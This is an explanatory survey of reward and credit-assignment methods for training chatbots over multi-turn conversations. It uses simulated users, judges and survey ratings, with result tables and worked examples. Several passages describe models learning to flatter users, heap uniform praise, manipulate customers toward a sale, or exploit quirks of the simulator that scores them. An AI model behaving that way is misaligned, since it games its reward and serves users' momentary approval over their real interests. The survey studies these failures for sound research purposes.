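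The researchers trained the reward models on 500 conversations, which contained about 30,000 utterances but only 500 survey answers, and tested them on 50 more. In the table below, the error is the mean squared difference between the summed scores and the survey answer, which has a maximum of 100. The last column shows how much the average score differed between utterances that met with a positive expression and the rest.

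| Reward model | Error in the total | Difference by expression |
|---|---|---|
| Same average prediction for every conversation | 245 | 0 |
| Uniform division (IRCR) | 394 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 286 | 0.003 |
| RRD, $K = 32$ | 172 | 0.007 |
| Facial expression alone | 1,546 | 0.256 |
| GELI (RRD and facial expression) | 177 | 0.063 |

Uniform division and RUDDER did worse than predicting the average every time. RRD only cut the typical error from 15.7 points to 13.1. One reason may be that about 77% of survey answers were 70 or higher, which left little variation to learn from.

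Facial expression alone had more than six times the error of the constant prediction, though rescaling the sum would remove much of that error. The hint is 0 or 1 for each utterance, and about 40% of expressions counted as happy, so the scores would add up to roughly 40 in a conversation of 100 utterances and 80 in one of 200, whatever the listener thought of it. Faces may still carry information, but the result shows that a developer cannot add up smiles and treat the total as a rating.

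Lee and colleagues then used each reward model to train Llama 2, an open language model, and asked 300 crowd workers to mark which replies met various criteria. The figures are percentages of replies marked.

| | Likely to make the user feel positive | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untrained | 26.7 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Trained with RRD | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained with facial expression alone | 25.3 | 26.0 | 90.0 |
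| Trained with GELI | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.7 |
| What the person really said | 16.3 | 17.3 | 85.3 |

RRD alone fit the survey answers best, but it made the chatbot worse on all eight criteria in the study. According to Lee and colleagues, it gave nearly every utterance a similar score. GELI fit the survey answers slightly less well, but its scores varied more between utterances, and the chatbot clearly improved on six criteria.

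The real human replies scored badly, probably because many were scraps of transcribed speech such as "Uh huh. Yeah." Raters judged single written replies, so the study did not measure whether training made a half-hour conversation with the chatbot more enjoyable. The researchers ran each training set-up only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Asking a language model to divide the score

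*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the regression with a prompt. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini a CANDOR transcript and the listener's survey score, and asked it to divide the score among the other speaker's utterances. Each utterance could get a positive, negative or zero value, but the values had to add up to the survey score. A multimodal version added written descriptions of the listener's pitch, gaze, nods and expressions. The researchers then trained a small text-only reward model to reproduce o3-mini's scores, and used it to train Llama 2. They call the method LLM-GELI.

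The error in the total fell to about 25, compared with 177 for GELI, but o3-mini had been shown the correct total and told to match it. The text-only version gave almost the same average score to utterances that the listener met with a positive expression as to the rest (a difference of −0.001). Adding descriptions of the listener raised the difference to 0.012, still well below GELI's 0.063.

Human raters found modest gains on CANDOR. They marked 25.3% of replies from the text-only version of LLM-GELI as likely to make the user feel positive, compared with 22.0% for untrained Llama 2 and 25.7% for GELI. They found 18.0% of the text-only version's replies interesting, and 21.7% of the multimodal version's, up from 8.7% for untrained Llama 2. So LLM-GELI roughly matched GELI without a hand-designed rule for interpreting faces.

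On a set of emotional support conversations, raters thought 36% of the multimodal version's replies would make the user feel positive, up from 17%. But the share of replies that made sense fell from 92% to 77%, a poor trade for someone who needs advice. These results again come from single training runs, and according to the paper, small changes to the prompt can alter the scores considerably.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the rewards for individual utterances must add up to the conversation's final score. It used simulated social tasks, such as negotiation, between two language models with private goals. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rated how much each utterance had contributed to the final score. The researchers turned these ratings into rewards in several ways and measured how well the trained model achieved its goals in difficult scenarios, on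 a scale up to 10.

| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| The whole final score | 5.61 |
| The whole score for one utterance, zero for the rest | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the final score | 6.74 |
| The final score times a free rating from 0 to 1 | 7.21 |

The model scored 6.76 before reinforcement learning, so only the free ratings helped. Letting GPT-4o read the whole conversation before rating each utterance also helped. With the full method, which also scored relationship-building and information-seeking, the model reached 7.81 this way, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o saw only the conversation up to that point.

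GPT-4o supplied the training labels and also judged these results. Human raters scored the full method at 5.89 and the version trained on goals alone at 5.80, a much smaller gap than the one between GPT-4o's scores of 7.81 and 7.21. Yu and colleagues report that different language models assign similar credit, with correlations above 0.7. The labels are therefore fairly reproducible, but models trained on similar text could make the same errors in judging what makes a conversation go well.

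### Rewards hidden in a second model's probabilities

The methods so far either fit a network to the totals or ask a model for its opinion. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, get turn scores from a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, which starts as a copy of the policy. Each turn's score measures how much more probable $\pi_\phi$ makes the reply than a fixed reference model does:

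$$\rho_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores. The researchers trained $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these scores predicted the outcome of the conversation. The model therefore raises the probability of replies that tend to occur in successful conversations, and $\rho_k$ measures the increase. Earlier work had used such ratios for individual tokens, but those scores fluctuated greatly during training. Summing them over a turn made them much more stable.

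One version, ITPO, uses $\rho_k$ directly as the reward. Another, Norm-ITPO, converts the scores into shares of the actual outcome $R$:

$$r_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{\rho_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 1$ and scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first turn gets 48% of the outcome and the others get 17.5% each. A small $\eta$ gives nearly all of the outcome to the highest-scoring turn, while a large one divides it almost evenly. The shares are never negative, so a harmful reply in a successful conversation still gets some credit. However, GRPO can give that reply a negative advantage by comparing it with the same turn in other attempts.

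Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small model with simulated users. This table gives the results with GRPO.

| Reward for each turn | Maths tutoring (accuracy, %) | Document writing (overlap with target text) | Medical consultation (diagnosis score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Whole outcome | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random shares | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Shares chosen by an LLM judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
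| ITPO | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| Norm-ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

Norm-ITPO beat the whole-outcome reward on all three tasks, though its lead over the LLM judge was tiny on two of them. Three experts marked the best and worst turn in 32 conversations. ITPO agreed with 47 of the 64 labels and Norm-ITPO with 48, compared with 16 expected by chance. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro agreed with 58.

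Every practice conversation in these tasks has an outcome, as in the negotiation games used to test IterPO. Here the outcome is scored against a correct answer, a target document or a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues did not test the method on users' ratings.

### Many divisions have the same total

Conversation B's rating of 5 is 1.5 above the average for A and B. Here are three ways to divide that surplus.

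| Division | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.375 | +1.5 |
| In proportion to changes in satisfaction | −0.75 | +0.375 | +1.125 | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Everything to the first question | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |

All three fit the rating perfectly, but they assign different credit to the uncomfortable first question. The rating would be the same whether the question annoyed the user and later replies won them back, or it made the user think properly about money and so allowed the rest of the conversation to succeed.

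More data would not determine how to divide the score among the turns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that even the exact total for every possible episode determines the step rewards only up to potential-based shaping, and doesn't constrain the rewards for steps that can never occur. When the state is the whole conversation so far, any division that keeps the totals remains possible.

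This ambiguity doesn't matter if the developer trains on returns, since the return from the first turn is +1.5 in every row of the table. But GELI, LLM-GELI and Sotopia-RL train each reply on its own score, as does ITPO when combined with GRPO, so how the score is divided determines whether training encourages or discourages the first question. Summing the scores into returns avoids this problem, but then the only possible benefit of dividing the total is less noise.

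Regression can also assign credit wrongly because replies are not assigned to users at random. Distressed users probably receive more comforting replies, and they may also leave lower ratings. A network fitted to end-of-dialogue scores would then give comforting replies a low score even if they helped every distressed user.

A turn's causal credit depends on what rating the user would have given if the model had replied differently. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes methods that estimate this by replacing an action with a default and comparing the outcomes. Effects measured this way need not add up to the turns' combined effect. Suppose that the first question in B reveals the user's savings, the third reply uses them in a plan, and removing either one, or both, lowers the rating from 5 to 3. The separate effects add up to 4 points, but the combined effect is only 2.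 A turn's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average contribution over every order in which the turns could be added. Here each of the two turns gets 1 point, which adds up to the combined effect, but only because the method uses a rule for sharing joint credit.

Even direct experiments give noisy estimates of a turn's effect. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which a program can return to the same point and try again. Zhang ran 27,520 continuations from 172 fixed turns, in two independent batches, and compared the estimated effects of changing an action. The correlation between the two batches was 0.74 for the estimates' values but only 0.33 for their ranks. A few large effects can produce this pattern even if the order of the others is mostly chance. In 30 failed attempts, switching to a better action at turns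 chosen by credit-related scores raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. Choosing turns by these scores beat choosing them at random by 3.3 points, a gap too uncertain to count as a real difference.

With real users, a developer can randomise the opening instead. Half of those who ask about quitting could get a hard question first and the other half a reassuring reply, with the same model continuing both conversations. The difference in average ratings then estimates the effect of the opening, provided users in both groups are equally likely to leave a rating. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer needs about 400 ratings per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point effect at the 5% significance level. At a response rate of 2%, that means 20,000 conversations per group to estimate the average effect of one kind of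 opening.

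## Training on both kinds of score at once

Methods that divide a final score among the turns have to infer what each reply contributed. Some user simulators remove part of this need by recording the simulated user's state after every reply, which gives each turn its own score. A developer can then train on the turn scores and the final score together, but it is difficult to combine them so that the turn scores add detail without changing which conversations count as good.

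### EIBench: a simulated user with two states

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,222 role-play scenarios of four types for emotional conversations, with 213 kept for testing. The test scenarios come from situations that people wrote or collected. The language model Gemini-3.1-Pro generated the training scenarios from lists of keywords.

| Type | Example | Goal |
|---|---|---|
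| Support | A user laid off after eight years has not told their family | Comfort the user |
| Defense | A customer demands a refund after the deadline | Keep to the policy and stay warm |
| Repair | The model plays a partner who forgot an anniversary | Admit the mistake and rebuild trust |
| Charm | The model plays a student meeting a reserved new roommate | Build rapport |

Another language model, Qwen3-Max, plays the user from a written profile. After each reply it updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship (roughly, trust). It then writes the user's next message and decides whether to continue, for up to eight turns. It is instructed to limit most changes to 8 points per turn, not to accept apologies too quickly, and to penalise lecturing, repetition and long replies.

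The outcome score depends only on where the two states end up. Each scenario has three anchors for each state: the starting value, a realistic success and a clear failure. A final value $x$ scores

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{success}} - x_{\text{start}}} & \text{if } x \text{ moved towards success} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{failure}} - x_{\text{start}}} & \text{if } x \text{ moved towards failure} \end{cases}$$

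with limits at −1 and +1. Suppose negative emotion starts at 75, with success at 35 and failure at 95. Ending at 55 scores +0.5, and ending at 85 scores −0.5. The outcome score is the average for the two states, which the results below multiply by 100. Success in the refund scenario means a calmer customer who is still willing to talk, since no refusal is likely to delight them.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models, and all scored below zero on Defense, so the simulated user typically ended up worse off than at the start. Most did well on Support and Charm, where warmth is usually enough. Like Defense, Conversation B requires the model to risk displeasing the user, in this case by asking hard questions of someone who wants to quit their job.

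### Checks against a second simulator and people

The researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulating the user, to see whether the scores depended on Qwen3-Max. Each model ranked higher when it simulated the user itself. Qwen3-Max came 3rd with itself as the user and 11th with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came 2nd with itself and 10th with Qwen3-Max. Without these two models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93.

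Human annotators then played the user. Each talked to two anonymous models in parallel about the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better. Zhu and colleagues built a third ranking from 4,416 such comparisons by 42 annotators. It had a correlation of 0.82 with the Qwen3-Max ranking and 0.70 with the DeepSeek one.

These figures depend heavily on two small Qwen models that came last in all three rankings. Without them, the correlations with the human ranking fall to 0.71 and 0.52. People ranked two Gemini models first and second, but one of them placed much lower under both simulators. Zhu and colleagues suggest that annotators liked phrases such as "let's figure this out together", to which the simulators gave less weight. The simulators can be used to separate poor models from good ones, but they are less reliable for ranking good models, and training requires distinctions at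 least that fine.

### Why the turn rewards are centred

The researchers' training method, Centered Turn-Credit GRPO (CTC-GRPO), starts with GRPO's usual advantage for the whole conversation, $A^{\text{out}}$, calculated from the outcome scores of eight attempts at the same scenario. It also gives each turn a reward for the change in the user's state:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{fall in negative emotion}}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{rise in relationship}}{100}$$

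The obvious way to combine the two is to add them, with a weight $\alpha$ on the turn reward. If $\bar r$ is the average turn reward in the conversation, the sum splits into two parts:

$$A^{\text{out}} + \alpha r_t = \underbrace{(A^{\text{out}} + \alpha \bar r)}_{\text{same for every turn}} + \underbrace{\alpha (r_t - \bar r)}_{\text{differs between turns}}$$

The term $\alpha \bar r$ raises or lowers every turn in the conversation equally, so it acts as a second score for the whole conversation. It says nothing about which turn helped. CTC-GRPO removes it:

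$$A_t = A^{\text{out}} + \alpha (r_t - \bar r)$$

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the advantages of a conversation with $T$ turns still add up to $T \cdot A^{\text{out}}$. The turn rewards move credit between turns and leave the total unchanged. (If the loss gives each token equal weight, longer replies count for more and the cancellation is only approximate.)

The shared term can undo GRPO's subtraction of the group mean. Zhu and colleagues used $\alpha = 15$. Once the model improves the user's state by an average of 4 points per turn, the term adds $15 \times 0.04 = 0.6$ to every turn of every attempt. Two attempts with outcome advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 would then average +1.1 and +0.1, so training would reinforce the worse attempt as well as the better one.

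This example uses satisfaction changes as turn rewards and sets $\alpha = 1$. Based on the final ratings, conversation A (flattery) has an outcome advantage of −1 and conversation B (hard questions) has +1.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: change in satisfaction | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.075 |
| A: centred change | +0.375 | +0.075 | −0.025 | −0.425 | 0 |
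| A: advantage | −0.625 | −0.925 | −1.025 | −1.425 | −1 |
| B: change in satisfaction | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| B: centred change | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
| B: advantage | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |

Training still discourages every reply in A and encourages every reply in B. But most of the penalty in A now falls on the last reply, when the user's mood collapsed, and little falls on the flattery that led to the collapse. In B, the first hard question gets the least credit.

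A larger weight makes the problem worse. At $\alpha = 3$, the flattering opening gets +0.125 and the hard question +0.1, so training reinforces flattery slightly more, even though A is the worse conversation. Centring keeps each conversation's total fixed, but unlike potential-based shaping, it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because the turn reward counts only the immediate change.

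*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains a user simulator rather than an assistant. It compares each turn's reward with the mean and spread of the conversations' average rewards. This also preserves each conversation's average advantage, but preserving the average does little to constrain the advantages of individual turns. With the satisfaction changes above, the averages are still −1 for A and +1 for B, but the flattering opening gets +3.3 and the hard question gets −2.4.

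The weight of 15 in EIBench is less extreme than it sounds, because a turn's reward typically differs from the conversation's average by only about 0.01, or 1 point. In a conversation with an outcome advantage of 1, training discourages a turn only if it scored more than 6.7 points below the average turn. The usual limit of 8 points per turn allows this, but it should be uncommon.

### What each part contributed

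Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Charm | Defense | Repair | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Full method | +37.8 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +43.5 | +22.4 |
| Without a floor on the spread | +37.2 | −11.1 | +10.1 | +30.2 | +14.4 |
| Without centring | +14.2 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +23.6 | +10.0 |
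| Without turn feedback | +22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |

Training on the final score alone improved the model by 17.5 points, but progress stopped after about 80 of the 250 steps. Without centring, the reward began to fall soon after it became positive, as expected given the shared term. The floor stops GRPO from dividing by a standard deviation below 0.1, which limits how much it exaggerates small differences. The same floor would help with user ratings.

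No version used turn feedback alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the final score contributed to the full method. It also didn't test subtracting the whole group's average turn reward instead of each conversation's own. That would also stop the shared term from reinforcing every attempt, so it remains unclear whether each conversation's total needs to stay fixed. The table gives one result per version and no measure of variation between runs.

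EIBench is also an unusually favourable setting for turn feedback. The user's final state is the starting state plus all the turn-by-turn changes, except when the state reaches the limits of 0 or 100, so the turn rewards break down the same quantity the outcome score measures. A real user's final rating may weight turns differently or reflect something that no turn score captured.

The gains partly carried over to other tests.

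| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIBench, Qwen3-Max as user | −22.4 | +22.4 | +3.4 | +28.7 |
| EIBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | −23.7 | +16.6 | +5.8 | +18.9 |
| SAGE (emotional support) | 16.3 | 28.7 | 27.5 | 39.6 |
| EQBench3 (social reasoning) | 73.5 | 80.1 | 74.3 | 84.5 |

The 8B model kept most of its improvement with the unfamiliar simulator. The 32B model improved by 25.3 points with Qwen3-Max, the simulator used in its training, and by 13.1 with the other, so about half of its gain was specific to Qwen3-Max. For the 8B model, the drop between simulators was largest on Charm and Support, which depend most on subjective judgments of warmth. Scores on a maths competition fell by 2 to 4 points, while other general abilities barely changed.

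### MICA: using each turn score twice

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), first posted as *MAPO*, combined immediate and long-term credit without a separate final score. It adapted EMPA, a test of emotional support in which one language model plays the user and another judges every reply. EMPA represents the user's unmet needs as a point $(x, y, z)$, whose coordinates stand for the need to be understood, to be comforted and to be encouraged to act. At the origin, all three needs are met.

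The reward, which the researchers call the incremental distance reward, is the reduction in the distance to the origin:

$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad \phi = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

A user at (3, 4, 0) is 5 units away. A reply that reduces the second need by 1 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that reduces the first need by 1 gets 0.53, so reducing the larger need is rewarded more. The reward has the form of potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because MICA has no other reward and $r_t$ leaves out the 0.95 discount that MICA applies to returns.

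MICA then calculates two advantages for each turn and averages them:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G_t - \text{mean of returns at turn } t}{\text{std of returns at turn } t} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r_t - \text{mean of all turn rewards}}{\text{std of all turn rewards}}$$

MICA compares each return $G_t$ with returns at the same turn number in the other attempts, because returns change systematically as a conversation goes on. Immediate rewards show no such trend, so MICA compares them across all turns of all four attempts. The conversations diverge after the first reply, so turn 5 in two attempts may involve quite different situations.

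The return is higher in conversation B than in conversation A at every turn, which gives an advantage of −1 for each turn in A and +1 for each turn in B. At the start, however, the immediate rewards are higher in A. The combined advantage is +0.06 for A's flattering opening and +0.09 for B's hard question, so training hardly distinguishes between them. By the last turn, the combined advantage is −1.50 in A and +0.86 in B.

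The combination worked well on EMPA itself. The table gives scores averaged over three runs. GRPO received the sum of the same turn rewards as one number per conversation. The column for turn rewards alone shows results for REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that scored much like GRPO when it also received only the sum.

| Model | Before training | GRPO on the sum | Turn rewards alone | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
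| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |

This supplies a version of the comparison that EIBench lacks. Training on turn rewards alone beat training on the sum for every model, and adding returns helped further. Immediate rewards ignore later effects, but that did little harm here, perhaps because a comforting reply to a distressed user seldom makes things worse later. The job question is different because a pleasant reply to it can be harmful.

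The gains were smaller outside EMPA. The 32B model gained 15.3 points on EMPA but only 1.7 on each of two other tests of emotional intelligence.

### MICA's ablations

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the remaining distance instead of the change. When rewards were compared across all turns, Qwen3-8B scored 18.2 on EMPA after training on the distance and 38.5 after training on the change. Much of the distance depends on earlier replies, so a poor reply late in a good conversation looks better than a good reply early on. Comparing only replies at the same turn number removes part of this distortion, and it narrowed the gap, with scores of 31.5 for the distance and 34.0 for the change.

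The evidence for mixing the two advantages is less consistent. In the main ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, the model passed 8.7 of EMPA's 30 cases with the mixture, 6.7 with returns alone and 6.0 with immediate rewards alone. In a separate test of different weights, with five trials each, the figures were 9.0, 8.4 and 8.0. Mixing helped much less there, but its results were steadier than those with immediate rewards alone (a standard deviation of 0.71 versus 2.55). More weight on returns also made conversations longer, from an average of 26.9 turns to 32.3. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of sustained support, but users may not want longer conversations.

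Changing the judge made little difference. The researchers trained with three language models as judges, and the final scores for any one trained model differed by at most 2.7 points. The judges set rewards at different levels but mostly agreed on their direction. But all three followed EMPA's definition of empathy, so their agreement does not show that users would feel better.

A sample conversation from the paper gives some reason for doubt. The user has finally learned to parallel park, and the model responds with twelve rounds of affirmation. It calls the driving licence a medal and the user's hopes of promotion and a car "a future you've walked toward step by step." The judge gave 11 of the 12 replies the same score, +1 on each need. Scores this uniform give little basis for assigning credit, and they reward praise every time.

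### Looking a few turns ahead

A designer can also score a reply by what happens over the next few turns, which captures some delayed effects without including everything that follows. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this by returning the simulator to the same point for each candidate reply and continuing the conversation. The reward is the change in the user's state up to three turns later.

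For the job question, the length of this window decides which opening wins.

| Turns counted | Flattery | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

NeMo, a method from Bo and colleagues, tracks emotional relief and progress in the user's thinking separately, and weights them by what the simulated user needs at that moment. It raised the average of the two scores from 58.9 to 79.1, compared with 66.9 for an earlier method that rewarded emotion alone. Because NeMo changes several things at once, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from looking ahead. The method also needs to return the user to an earlier point in the conversation, so it cannot be trained directly on real conversations.

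### Rewards on different scales, and rewards with a price

Final and turn rewards often measure different things. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), the final reward depended on whether a simulated customer agreed to buy, with a penalty subtracted for breaking sales rules. The turn reward came from simple rules that favoured replies of about 30 tokens and penalised repetition and copying from sales scripts.

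If final rewards have a standard deviation of 10 and turn rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, adding them and normalising the sum leaves the turn rewards with almost no effect. Yang and colleagues' method, DuCA, therefore trains a separate network to predict each kind of return and normalises the two advantages separately before adding them.

The conversion rate was 24.4% with DuCA, 22.9% with GRPO and 22.2% before reinforcement learning. Repetition between replies was 2.7% with DuCA and 15.3% with GRPO. The separate normalisation explains little of either difference. Without it, the conversion rate was still 24.1% and repetition fell to 1.7%, though compliance with sales rules also fell, from 66.7 to 64.1. Training on single turns instead of whole conversations lowered the conversion rate much more, to 21.6%.

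A sale is also a questionable measure of whether a conversation was good for the customer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such training could teach an agent to manipulate people's preferences.

In customer service the company has the opposite worry, that the agent will buy satisfaction with refunds. EIBench's score attaches no cost to concessions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, added one to a simulation of food delivery complaints. Their method, InteractCS-RL, gives each turn the reward

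$$R_{\text{final satisfaction}} + R_{\text{turn}} - \lambda \cdot (\text{1 if the agent issues a voucher, otherwise 0})$$

and normalises it across all turns. A language model sets $R_{\text{turn}}$ by checking the reply against written principles, such as empathy and company rules. The penalty $\lambda$ adjusts itself during training. It rises when more than 30% of conversations end in a voucher and falls when fewer do.

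| Version (Qwen2.5-7B, harder customers) | Satisfaction out of 5 | Logic out of 12 | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.13 | 6.87 | 77.5% |
| Full method | 2.74 | 10.07 | 30.8% |
| Without the voucher penalty | 2.60 | | 38.8% |
| Turn principles only | 2.42 | 10.21 | 41.2% |

An agent trained only on the principles reasoned well and followed procedure, but it resolved fewer complaints to the customer's satisfaction. Standard GRPO reached a satisfaction score of 2.67, close to the full method's 2.74, so most of the improvement in satisfaction did not require turn feedback. The turn principles mainly improved the logic score, which was 9.56 without them. The simulated customers were slightly happier with the agent that gave out fewer vouchers.

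### The next message as evidence about the last reply

The turn scores described so far come from a simulator's internal state, a judge or fixed rules. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) bases them on the user's reactions instead. The paper trains customer service agents that can look up and change records, for example to rebook a flight. Its method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), assigns each reaction to everything the agent did since the user's previous message.

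A reaction counts as +1 if the user confirms, closes the conversation or supplies information that the agent asked for. It counts as −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges the proposal or changes their mind, and 0 if the reaction is vague. FACA compares these values across attempts at the same point in the conversation, then adds the result to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5. The weight is low so that the reactions don't dominate the real goal.

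These reactions measure progress rather than pleasure, which would help with the job question. If a user is annoyed by "How much have you saved?" but answers it, the question would score +1. If the user objects to the question instead, it would score −1, even if it was the right thing to ask.

FACA's final score is also more trustworthy than those of the other methods, because a program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with training on this outcome alone, using three runs of each. Across nine test domains, the average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14B model. In a test with only one run, the gain disappeared when the researchers shifted the reactions by one segment or randomised them, so the content and timing of the reactions both mattered.

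The gains behind these averages vary widely by domain. On one of the two telecom tests, the 14B model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. Without the two telecom domains, the average gain is 2.7 points for the 8B model and only 0.4 for the 14B model. Telecom was not part of the reinforcement learning data, so the improvement there was real transfer to a new domain, but it is weak evidence of how much reactions help elsewhere.

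FACA is also hard to use with real users because its labels come from the simulator, which attaches a private tag, such as "confirm" or "challenge solution", to each message it writes. For real users, Zhao and colleagues propose extracting the labels from the message text. *ThoughtTrace* suggests that this would lose a lot of information, since users' messages revealed little of what they privately thought of the last reply.

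### How close the tests are to the training

Every method here gets its turn feedback easily because a simulator or judge supplies it during training. The same kind of system usually supplies the test scores too.

| Method | Source of reward in training | Source of scores in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| CTC-GRPO | Qwen3-Max as user | Qwen3-Max, then DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same profiles and anchors |
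| MICA | Qwen3-235B as user and judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as user and judge, within EMPA |
| DuCA | In-house simulated customers, rules and a judge | A language model judging simulated sales calls |
| InteractCS-RL | Qwen2.5-32B as customer and judge | DeepSeek-V3.2 as customer, and a language model judging dialogue quality |
| FACA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user, and a database check | A database check |

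Replacing the model behind the simulator is a useful test. In EIBench, it exposed the 32B model's weaker gains. But the new model usually works from the same profiles, scales and instructions. If those instructions reward the wrong thing, the new model will probably reward it too.

People have mostly checked the simulator rather than the trained assistant. EIBench's annotators rated the 15 existing models, not the ones that Zhu and colleagues trained. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and actual conversion rates across 50 combinations of product and customer type, which shows that the simulator can predict which products sell. But an agent trained to persuade the simulator may be less persuasive with real customers, because training reinforces whatever works on the simulator, including tactics that don't work on people.

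## Simulated users as the source of reward

Simulated users are useful even to developers with millions of logged conversations, because logs contain only what people did after the replies they actually received. If the model gave an answer, the log doesn't show how the user would have responded to a clarifying question. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a review of recent methods, gives this limitation as the reason simulators remain indispensable. GRPO relies on comparing different replies at the same point in a conversation. With a simulator, a developer can copy the user at any point and try eight replies on eight identical copies.

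### One simulated conversation, step by step

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small model at Tencent using only the feelings of simulated users as the reward. Their simulator, SAGE, began as a test of emotional support. A training conversation runs like this:

1. **Profile.** A language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. A user who asks about quitting might privately want permission to stay.
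2. **Hidden state.** The simulator keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100, which the policy never sees.
3. **Reply.** The policy answers the user's latest message.
4. **State update.** The simulator reasons about how the reply made the user feel, writes down these "inner thoughts" and changes the score.
5. **Next message.** It writes the user's response to fit the new score, the persona and the goal.
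6. **Stop decision.** The conversation ends when the user reaches their emotional goal, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns.
7. **Reward.** The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation.

Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because each change in the score follows from written reasoning. This is a weaker sense of "verifiable" than in maths, because the score is a language model's estimate of how an imaginary person feels.

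When the simulator ends a conversation can matter as much as the score it gives. In conversation A, flattery lifts satisfaction to 0.8 after one turn, but the user later has doubts. A simulator that stopped at 0.8 because the user felt better would give A a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.2. Conversation B, which ends at 0.9, would then lead by 0.1 instead of 0.7.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on emotional support and on everyday chat. A conversation counted as failed if the emotion score ended below 10. "With planning" means the policy wrote out its thoughts before each reply.

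| Training | Support score | Support failures | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with planning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with planning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |

The best model lost only about one point on a maths test and two on an instruction-following test. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so the table measures how well the policy learned to get high rewards from that simulator.

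During training, the policy began to use much more praise and deep empathy but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. The policy's instructions also set its goal as improving a friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer. This goal suits many of the distressed users in the scenarios, but someone deciding whether to resign also needs advice about money.

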